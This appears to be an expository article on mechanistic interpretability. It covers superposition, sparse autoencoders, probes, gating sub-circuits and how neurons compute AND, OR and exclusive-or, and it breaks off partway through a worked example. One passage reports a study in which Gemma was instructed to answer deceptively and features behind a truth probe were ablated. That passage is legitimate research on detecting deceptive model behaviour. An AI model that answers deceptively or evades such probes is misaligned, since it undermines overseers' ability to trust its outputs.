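# How Language Models Combine a Few Concepts to Decide Whether Another Applies: Finding and Testing Small Sub-circuits

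## Neurons, features and circuits in a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, although it will write one for either product alone. Mixing bleach and ammonia produces chloramine, a toxic gas, so to refuse for the right reason, the model must work out that two harmless products are dangerous together.

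The model may contain a unit that is inactive for bleach or ammonia alone but active when both appear. Looking for such units, and for the few simpler units that activate them, is a small part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. The model could also have learned "bleach and ammonia" as a single stock phrase associated with a warning. The two arrangements look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires knowing what the model's internal parts are.

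### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation):

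$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the original token encodings plus everything earlier components added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vector at each position it can draw on. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors to the current position. In the advertisement request, "bleach" and "ammonia" are at different positions. Computation at either position alone can't combine them,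 so attention has to carry information about bleach to the "ammonia" position, or information about both to a later position.

The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) then does its work at one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the stream vector into a much longer list of numbers, the function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the stream's size. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number in the long middle list is a neuron. Neuron $i$ has the activation $a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is its row of $W_1$ and determines which directions in the stream raise or lower the activation. The neuron's column of $W_2$ determines what it adds to the stream when active. Many newer models,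 including Llama 3, use a gated variant in which each activation is the product of two numbers computed from the stream, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

### Concepts, features and circuits

Neurons seem natural to study because $\sigma$ acts on each number in the middle list separately, so the individual numbers matter to the computation. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such special role. Using word encodings as an example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that applying an invertible linear transformation to the encodings and undoing it in the weights that follow changes every coordinate but leaves the model's output the same. The paper therefore uses the word "neuron" only where the architecture singles out the coordinates.

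In the stream, researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a direction, or a learned unit, that they take to represent one concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that is recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. If $\phi$ is the feature's direction and $h$ is an activation vector, the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ roughly measures how strongly the feature is present. Many researchers also assume that $h$ is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation rather than a law, because some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces or several dimensions.

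Definitions of "feature" also differ in strictness. Barez and colleagues require a feature to influence the behaviour associated with its concept, but common usage is looser. Lindsey and colleagues apply the word to every unit their tool learns, say only that these units often represent interpretable concepts, and concede that the notion remains fuzzy. A labelled feature is therefore only a candidate, and its label may not fit what the unit does.

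A circuit is a part of the model's graph of computations. Its nodes may be neurons, features, or whole attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the connections through which one node influences another. A circuit may describe a whole task, averaged over a dataset, or a single prompt. A circuit for the two cleaners would be tiny compared with most in the literature. It would consist of two input concepts, one unit that combines them, and the connections between them, and it would be part of a larger circuit that ends in the refusal.

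### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Elhage and colleagues observed that neurons in large language models seem rarely to represent a single concept. A neuron may respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. For several years most researchers considered it settled that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis, but in 2026 researchers again disputed how serious the problem is in practice.

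The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a single number $h = x_1 - x_2$ can represent two features with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ as the reading for the first and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then $h = 1$ and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, at strength 1, the readings are 0 and 1. If both are present at strength 1, then $h = 0$ and both readings are 0, so both features are lost. But if each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, they appear together on only one in ten thousand, so saving a dimension is worth the occasional error.

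Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn this trade-off without being designed to make it. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them, varying how often each feature was zero. When all the features were usually present, a network with a ReLU at its output kept the five most important ones and dropped the rest, just as a purely linear network does. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the calculation above. Storing extra features causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the ReLU, with a negative bias, filters out much of it.

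This way of packing features fails when two of them occur together, as they must in the bleach and ammonia case. Training presumably keeps concepts apart when their combination matters often enough. The toy experiment cannot confirm this, and the paper reporting it describes what carries over to real networks as very unclear.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Ordinary computation can also make neurons look polysemantic. A network that has to multiply $x$ by $y$ can use the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$ and build each square out of ReLU neurons. Some of those neurons will fire when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large. Someone who tests one quantity at a time will label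 them polysemantic, even though the network has only two quantities to represent and no shortage of neurons. A neuron that helps combine two concepts can thus look like one that responds to two unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features do not line up with neurons, one needs a way of finding them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from $z$. In the standard version training minimises

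$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

so that the copy is close (the first term) while few features are active at once (the second, with $\lambda$ setting the balance). Nobody tells it which concepts to find. People, or other language models, look afterwards at the texts that activate each feature most and give it a label. What the copy misses is the reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$, and it is not small. For one public autoencoder with 16,384 features, on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured a normalised squared error of 0.21, so about a fifth of the signal is in none of the features. The features themselves are also less solid than their labels suggest. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of them reappear when one trains the autoencoder again from a different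 random start. They also describe a failure in which a feature for "starts with S" stays silent on the word "short" because a more specific "short" feature has taken over its job. Anyone who wants to claim that a unit fires when one concept is present and another absent should worry about that one, since the silence of a feature does not show that its concept is missing.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes a state, a transcoder describes a step of computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, also through a long list of sparsely active features. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has a direction that activates it and a direction that it adds to the output, and one can calculate from the weights how strongly an earlier feature drives a later one. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each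 of which can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. When researchers replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with reconstructions of this kind, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts. For a given prompt, one can guarantee an exact match by adding back the missing amounts as "error nodes" and holding the attention patterns fixed, but the error nodes have no interpretation. If part of the step that joins bleach to ammonia falls into an error node, the resulting diagram will not show that part. The diagram also will not explain why attention brought the two together, because the attention patterns are held fixed.

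### A readable concept may go unused

Three interventions recur in this research. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. Patching replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. Steering raises or lowers a unit's activation to see what changes.

Researchers need them because a unit's activity can track a concept even if the model never uses that unit. Researchers usually detect a concept with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether the concept is present. A probe can score well for poor reasons, for instance by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard guard, a control task in which words receive random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels, its score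 is little evidence about the concept. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the activations contain the information, which may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later ones.

The clearest example comes from *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which examines transformers that count the objects in a picture. Such a model cuts the picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and gives its answer from one extra summary token. In the final layers, a probe can read the count accurately from the patches that contain objects, but those patches have no causal influence on the answer, apparently because attention no longer carries anything from them to the summary token. In the middle layers, the count is hard to read from the object patches, but intervening on them changes the model's prediction, so a search guided by probes alone would have picked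 the wrong layer.

Language models show something similar. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at trials on which a model gave a wrong answer. A probe on the last layer still recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time in one setting, 37 times the chance rate. The right value was present and, on those trials, did not decide the output. (On other trials it may well have done.)

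Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then broke down an existing truth probe into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and up to 27% with 54. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random ones 1%, though the probe-only features moved the probe's own score far more than the shared ones did. The size of the gap in flipped answers should be treated with caution, because the shared features were selected partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. When the team chose features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller,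 at 12.2% against 8.5%. Still, the features that best match a probe are evidently a poor guide to the ones that drive the answer.

Removing information can also give ambiguous results. Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, subtracts from each activation its component along the probe's direction $w$ and checks whether behaviour changes. If it does, the model was using something in that direction, provided the subtraction removed nothing else. If behaviour stays the same, the model may not have been using the concept, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

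## What it means for a few concepts to decide whether another applies

The concepts "bleach" and "ammonia" would explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal only if they jointly caused it. Finding units for them inside the model isn't enough, because a model can represent a concept without using it. Concepts can have this joint effect through a gating sub-circuit, which consists of a few input concepts, a unit that combines them, and the connections between them. Together, these parts determine whether the model treats a target concept as applying. Here the inputs are bleach and ammonia, and the target is something like "this mixture gives off a toxic gas".

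More exactly, let $x_i = 1$ if input concept $i$ is present and $x_i = 0$ if it is absent. A rule $f$ gives a value for every pattern of ones and zeros. The value may be the activation of the combining unit, or some measure of how far the model treats the target concept as applying. The sub-circuit exists if

- the model represents each input concept separately, upstream of the combining unit;
- changing these representations changes the combining unit's activation in the way $f$ predicts; and
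- changing the combining unit's activation changes whether the model treats the target concept as applying.

A model that had only memorised "bleach and ammonia" as a stock phrase would fail, because its separate representation of ammonia would not contribute to the warning.

The inputs are concepts, not words. Barez and colleagues note that it may take further context to determine whether a concept is present at all, as with "bank", so an input concept can itself be the result of an earlier gating sub-circuit. They also describe an easily interpreted neuron whose activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Manipulating it moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. The definition above requires the same of the combining unit, along with an account of where its activation comes from.

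### The rules

Two inputs, A and B, give four cases, and a rule assigns a value to each. The language examples are illustrations, not findings about any model.

| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | bleach, ammonia → toxic gas |
| A or B (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | surgeon, stethoscope → medicine |
| A unless B (AND-NOT, or veto) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "bank", river → finance |
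| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | praise for the food, praise for the service → favourable review |

With more inputs, the rule may depend only on how many of them are present. An e-mail might count as phishing if it has at least two of three signs: an urgent deadline, a link to follow and a request for a password.

| Rule for three inputs | None present | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
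| At least one (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

Under the additive rule, praise for the food moves the verdict by the same amount whether or not the reviewer also liked the service. Both concepts matter and both may be causes, but neither changes the other's effect. Anyone who claims that concepts gate a target has to rule this case out.

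The usual tool for that is the interaction contrast:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

Suppose a model warns the user with probability 0.9 when a request mentions both bleach and ammonia, 0.1 when it mentions only one, and 0 when it mentions neither. Adding ammonia raises the probability by 0.8 if the request already mentions bleach and by 0.1 if it doesn't. The contrast is the difference between these effects, $0.9 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.7$. If the effects of the two cleaners simply added up, the probability with both would be 0.2.

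For the exact rules in the two-input table, the contrast $I$ is 1 for AND, 0 for addition, and −1 for both OR and the veto. So $I$ can show that two concepts interact, but we need all four numbers to tell how.

A third input can also hide an interaction. In the phishing example, a deadline and a link are both necessary in e-mails that do not ask for a password, so their contrast is 1. In e-mails that do ask for one, either is enough, so the contrast is −1. If half of the e-mails with each combination of deadline and link ask for a password, the average contrast is exactly 0, and the effects of the deadline and the link will seem to add up even though they interact in every e-mail.

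### The contrast depends on the scale

Researchers measure a model's output in probabilities or in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 when the probability $p$ is one half and have no upper or lower limit. Log-odds are closer to how the model works, because a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities only at the end. The log-odds of one token against another are the difference between their logits.

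In the following table each input adds exactly 3 to the log-odds, whatever the other input does. Only the starting point differs.

| Scale | Neither | A only | B only | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, starting from −4 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| The same as probabilities | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.36 |
| Log-odds, starting from −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The same as probabilities | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.993 | −0.50 |

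When concepts simply add to a target's score, their combined effect on its probability resembles AND if the target is unlikely to begin with and OR if it is fairly likely. This interaction comes entirely from converting scores to probabilities, not from any unit combining the concepts.

Anyone who claims gating therefore has to state the scale on which it holds. Both scales are valid, and probabilities are the useful one for predicting how often the model will refuse. But a contrast of 0.36 in probabilities is not evidence that the model has a unit that combines the concepts.

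The 0.7 in the bleach example is not reliable either, because the contrast can disappear or reverse when measured in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability of 0 are infinite, so the 0 has to be replaced with a small number. With 0.01, the contrast in log-odds is about 2. With 1 in 730 it is exactly 0, and with anything smaller it is negative. The conclusion therefore depends on how rarely the model warns people when there is nothing to warn about, which takes thousands of trials to measure.

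Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the values in order. If ammonia has no effect without bleach and some effect with it, rescaling can't make the two effects equal, because equal values stay equal and unequal values stay unequal. The exact AND, OR and veto rules all have this property, but real measurements only approximate it.

It helps to measure at the unit that combines the concepts, because later layers use its activation directly. We also have to specify whether we measure before or after the activation function. This function can turn an additive weighted sum into a non-additive activation, which is how a network builds these rules.

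Scale matters for published results too. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, into AND, OR and "ADDER" gates. One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They removed one or two of the connections into a component and measured the change in the model's output using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two at AND gates, but little damage at OR gates. At ADDER gates, removing two did significantly more damage than removing one. AND gates typically joined components with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which suggests that some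 components serve as backups for others. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Removing two equal contributions that simply add up therefore raises it about four times as much as removing one, which makes them look a little like backups of each other. The number of gates of each kind also depends on the search method, since one method finds nearly equal numbers and another finds mostly ADDER gates. The nodes in this work are attention heads and MLP layers, so if a later component needs the output of two heads, the heads may be carrying two concepts or two parts of one.

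### Two awkward cases

Diners read "good" and "not bad" as favourable, and "bad" and "not good" as unfavourable. The unfavourable reading applies when exactly one of two concepts, a negation and a critical word, is present. This is exclusive-or, with values 0, 1, 1 and 0. Its contrast is −2, the most extreme possible for values between 0 and 1. No order-preserving change of scale can bring the contrast to zero, because adding "not" raises the value for "good" and lowers it for "bad". Exclusive-or therefore satisfies the definition, as AND does.

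Exclusive-or is much harder to find, though. Neither the negation nor the critical word makes a difference when averaged over texts with and without the other, so a search that examines one concept at a time on a balanced set of texts would discard both. The term "combining unit" also does not fit exclusive-or perfectly, because a single ReLU neuron cannot compute it directly from the two inputs. The unit that carries the decision has to read from intermediate units, which also belong to the sub-circuit.

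The other awkward case is a unit that is on by default. Suppose a unit is active on every text except jokes. Its only input turns it off, so there is no contrast to calculate, and the definition excludes it. But this depends on which texts were tested. If they were all factual statements, the unit may follow the rule "statement unless joke", a veto in which one of the inputs never varied. Adding questions and commands to the test would settle it.

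If either of two concepts can switch off a unit that is on by default, the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the contrast is 1, the same as for AND. Such a unit is also hard to label by the common method of looking at the texts that activate it most, since those texts may have nothing in common except that both concepts are missing.

### Arrangements that look similar

Several concepts can also act in sequence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from a city to its state to the state's capital, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin. Ablation alone can make such a chain look like an AND rule, because removing either Dallas or Texas stops the model from reaching Austin. Activating a concept directly distinguishes the two. Activating "Texas" makes Dallas unnecessary, whereas under an AND rule that requires bleach and ammonia, activating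 "ammonia" does not make up for missing bleach. A step within a chain can still follow an AND rule. Texas should lead to Austin only if the text asks for a capital, so that step presumably needs both inputs.

Units may also be active together without affecting one another. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds each feature as a weighted sum of a few neurons that tend to be active at the same time. In experiments on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features worked better for steering than sparse autoencoder features did. The neurons in a feature jointly represent a concept, but they could do so even if each neuron's effect were entirely independent of the others.

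The word "gating" also has an unrelated use. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply the output of every attention head by a coefficient between 0 and 1. They train only these coefficients, not the model's weights, so that the model predicts a task's text as well as possible. They train them twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head is "facilitating" if its coefficient stays near 1 both times, "interfering" if it stays near 0 both times, and "irrelevant" if it follows the push. The researchers add these gates from outside, and each coefficient is the same for every text in the task, so the gates don't open or close in response to concepts in the text.

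Their results do suggest that heads interact. Nam and colleagues ran the procedure with ten random seeds on each of four Llama 3 models and three tasks. In at least one run, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering. But on the syntax and common-sense tasks, fewer than 5% of heads were facilitating in every run for most of the models. Whether a head matters seems to depend on which other heads are available, though this leaves open what any of them represents. (The gated MLP layers of Llama 3 are yet another use of the word.)

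### Boolean labels for neurons

A gating rule is most similar to a logical formula that describes when a neuron is active. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced such formulas as neuron labels. Earlier work had labelled each neuron with the single human concept that matched it best, such as "dog".

They started with an image classifier and a collection of pictures in which people had marked where each of 1,105 concepts appears. For each neuron they took the 0.5% of image positions with the highest activation as the places where the neuron is "on". They then scored a candidate label by intersection over union:

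$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{positions where the neuron is on and the label applies}}{\text{positions where the neuron is on or the label applies}}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets of positions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The search started from single concepts, added others with AND, OR and NOT, kept the ten best formulas at each step, and stopped at a fixed length. One neuron received the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which has the form of a veto.

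The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. The longer formulas were unlikely to score lower, because the search includes the shorter ones. A score of 0.099 is still a loose fit, since it means the neuron and the formula overlap on only about a tenth of their combined area. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, later pointed out that these formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations and may not hold for lower ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that a search which keeps only a few formulas at each step may miss the best one.

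A perfect fit would still not show that the network computes the formula, partly because the formula can only use concepts that somebody has labeled. Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best-fitting formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". On inspection, the neuron was detecting a single visual pattern, vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for, rather than combining three concepts.

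A better-known neuron, in the early image model InceptionV1, may be another such case. Researchers long cited it as an example of one neuron mixing two concepts, cat faces and car fronts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that it responds to the pointed, V-shaped contour they share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it is also active for pool tables but not for the face of a dobermann. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

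The dataset may also lack the cases needed to distinguish two formulas. If ammonia never appears in it without bleach, "bleach AND ammonia" and "ammonia" are true of exactly the same texts, and no score can distinguish them. Each missing combination of inputs doubles the number of rules that fit equally well. Even when every combination is present, an earlier unit may have combined the concepts, with the labelled neuron only passing on the result. The score also doesn't measure whether later layers use the neuron.

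Mu and Andreas tested some labels by editing the input. In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, one neuron's label was mainly the word "nobody" in the second sentence, and its weights favoured the answer "contradiction". They took a pair the network had judged correctly, "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and "The ladies are cooking", and changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The right answer was now "neutral", but the network answered "contradiction", as they had predicted from the label. In the image classifier, turning the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the answer to "grotto". So the labels have some predictive value. But such an edit affects everything in the network that responds to the word or the colour, so it cannot show that this particular neuron changed the answer. Mu and Andreas warn against treating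 the labels as causal proof.

Labels for features show the same gap as labels for neurons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. For each autoencoder and each letter, the study selected the most specific feature active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

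They then had a language model write a short rule for such features and apply it to tokens it had not seen. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on a held-out sample, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed tokens and false alarms, was only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample did not contain the different groups of tokens in their true proportions, which favours rules that are too broad.

Zhang and colleagues also studied combinations directly. They took 120 pairs of features that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict, and asked for a rule describing the tokens on which both were active. The rule reached an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of the pairs. For example, a feature for ancient peoples and places and a feature for words meaning "outdated" overlapped on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Six pairs had no describable pattern in common, including features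 that were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict. A language model asked whether each overlap captured what its two features shared answered yes about equally often for overlaps with good and bad rules, so plausibility is a poor guide to whether an overlap has a good rule.

Rules for tokens where one feature was active and the other was not did no better than chance. This is evidence against interpreting a pair of features as "A but not B" merely because their activations differ. It is only weak evidence about whether one concept can prevent another from applying in ordinary text, because the tokens were tested without context, such as a mention of a river that could change the meaning of "bank".

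Even when the overlap of two features matches a concept well, the model may not compute that overlap. None of the 36 autoencoders had a single feature that was a good match for "has a leading space and a capital letter", but in 36% of them the overlap of two features was a good match. The researchers computed this AND themselves from two lists of tokens. To find out whether Gemma computes it too, one would have to look for a later unit that takes both features as input, change one of the features, and see whether the effect depends on the other.

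## How a network computes a combination of concepts

A unit that is active only when two features are both present needs very little machinery. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from a single ReLU neuron. Let $a$ be 1 if the first input concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and likewise $b$ for the second. Then this neuron computes AND:

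$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The sum inside the brackets is −1 with neither concept, 0 with one and 1 with both. Each concept raises the sum by 1, whether or not the other is present. ReLU then replaces −1 with 0, so its output is 0 with neither concept or only one, and 1 with both.

### Other rules from the same neuron

Changing the weights and the bias gives other rules. Two neurons, with a later layer subtracting one from the other, give a few more.

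| Computation | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | active if at least one is present |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A unless B |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | exclusive-or |

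The neuron with no bias resembles OR, but it computes the additive rule. A true OR also needs the second neuron, which cancels the extra 1 when both concepts are present. The veto uses a negative weight, so the second concept subtracts what the first one added, and ReLU stops the result from going below zero.

With $n$ inputs, a bias of $-(k-1)$ makes a neuron active when at least $k$ of them are present. For the phishing e-mail with three warning signs, a bias of −1 gives outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 2 for none, one, two and three signs. Changing only the bias, to −2, makes the neuron an AND of all three.

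The AND neuron computes AND only when its inputs are close to 0 or 1, and real activations are not exactly 0 or 1. If a text is so strongly about bleach that $a = 2$, the neuron has an activation of 1 even when ammonia is absent, the same as when both concepts are present at strength 1. If both are present at strength 0.5, the activation is 0.

Hänni and colleagues call a concept $\varepsilon$-linearly represented if some fixed weighted sum of the activations is always within $\varepsilon$ of 1 when the concept is present and within $\varepsilon$ of 0 when it is absent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the AND neuron has an activation of at most 0.2 when only one concept is present and at least 0.8 when both are, so later layers can easily tell the cases apart. Many probes meet only a weaker standard, in which some threshold separates "present" from "absent" but the values on each side may vary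 widely. Hänni and colleagues prove that a probe can read some pairs of concepts perfectly by this weaker standard, yet no threshold can pick out their AND even after another MLP layer has processed the activations.

### Neurons that multiply

Most current language models use gated neurons of a kind called SwiGLU, whose activation is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g)\times u, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

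where $g$ (the "gate") and $u$ (the "up" value) are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. Swish is a smooth version of ReLU. It is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and close to 0 when $g$ is very negative, but in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at its lowest.

Multiplication is a natural way to compute AND. Suppose the gate measures bleach, the up value measures ammonia, and each is 2 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. The activation is about 3.52 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases. This neuron needs no bias, and even a very strong bleach signal cannot activate it alone, because the signal is multiplied by an up value of 0.

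The gate and the up value can also be negative, so there are four combinations of signs:

| Gate | Up | Swish(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.76 | −3.52 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| −2 | −2 | −0.24 | 0.48 |

In the last row, two negative values give a positive activation because Swish(−2) is slightly below zero and multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. With a ReLU in place of Swish, the last two rows would be exactly 0. The double-negative activation is only about a seventh of the double-positive one, but it isn't always negligible. For example, a gate value of −1.3 with an up value of −10 gives an activation of about 2.8.

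A neuron adds its output direction to the stream when its activation is positive and subtracts that direction when its activation is negative. The two signs usually come from different texts. Suppose a neuron's gate is high on the word "bank", and its up value is positive in texts about money and negative in texts about rivers. The neuron would push the model towards finance in the texts about money and away from it in the texts about rivers. Someone who looked only at the texts with the highest activations would label it "bank, in the financial sense" and miss its effect in texts about rivers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, finds that neurons exert most of their influence at both ends of their range, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. Each end, or pole, therefore needs its own description.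 Even one pole can have two sources, since an activation is positive when the gate and up values are both positive or both negative.

A concept can veto another in such a neuron in two ways. If the vetoing concept pushes the gate from 2 down to −4, the activation falls from 3.52 to about −0.14, so the neuron is nearly off. If it instead pushes the up value from 2 to −2, the activation becomes −3.52, and the neuron counts against the target concept as strongly as it previously counted for it. Both loosely fit the description "A unless B", but the second reverses the neuron's effect instead of nearly removing it.

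One SwiGLU neuron can even compute exclusive-or, which a single ReLU neuron cannot. It can do this with a gate of $2(a+b)$ and an up value of $2-(a+b)$. With neither concept the gate is 0, and with both the up value is 0, so the activation is 0 either way. With exactly one concept, the activation is $1.76 \times 1$. The constant 2 in the up value has to come from a bias or from something in the stream that is the same for every text. This doesn't show that trained models often use their neurons this way, but it does mean that a search for sub-circuits in current models can't assume that exclusive-or takes several neurons.

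### Attention can also impose a condition

Attention has to bring the input concepts to one token position before any of these neurons can combine them, but it can also take part in the decision. If $s_j$ is the match score between a head's query and the key at position $j$, the head gives that position the weight

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The head passes on the information in the position's value vector in proportion to this weight. If the score is high only where some concept is present, then whether the head passes on the information depends on that concept.

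The clearest worked example comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study. The researchers wanted circuits small enough to draw completely, so they trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. The models share GPT-2's general design and were trained on Python code written by OpenAI's larger models. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places in the stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

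One of the 20 tasks Gao and colleagues tested is closing a string. If the code contains an opening bracket followed by a double quotation mark, the string must end with a double mark, and if the opening mark is single, it must end with a single one. To find the part of the model that does this, they gave every node a switch. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. They trained the switches, but not the model's weights, to keep the task error below a set level with as few nodes as possible. They then removed a few useless nodes by hand and checked their descriptions of the rest by patching. Each circuit they interpreted this way took a researcher about a day.

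The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. A "quote type" signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
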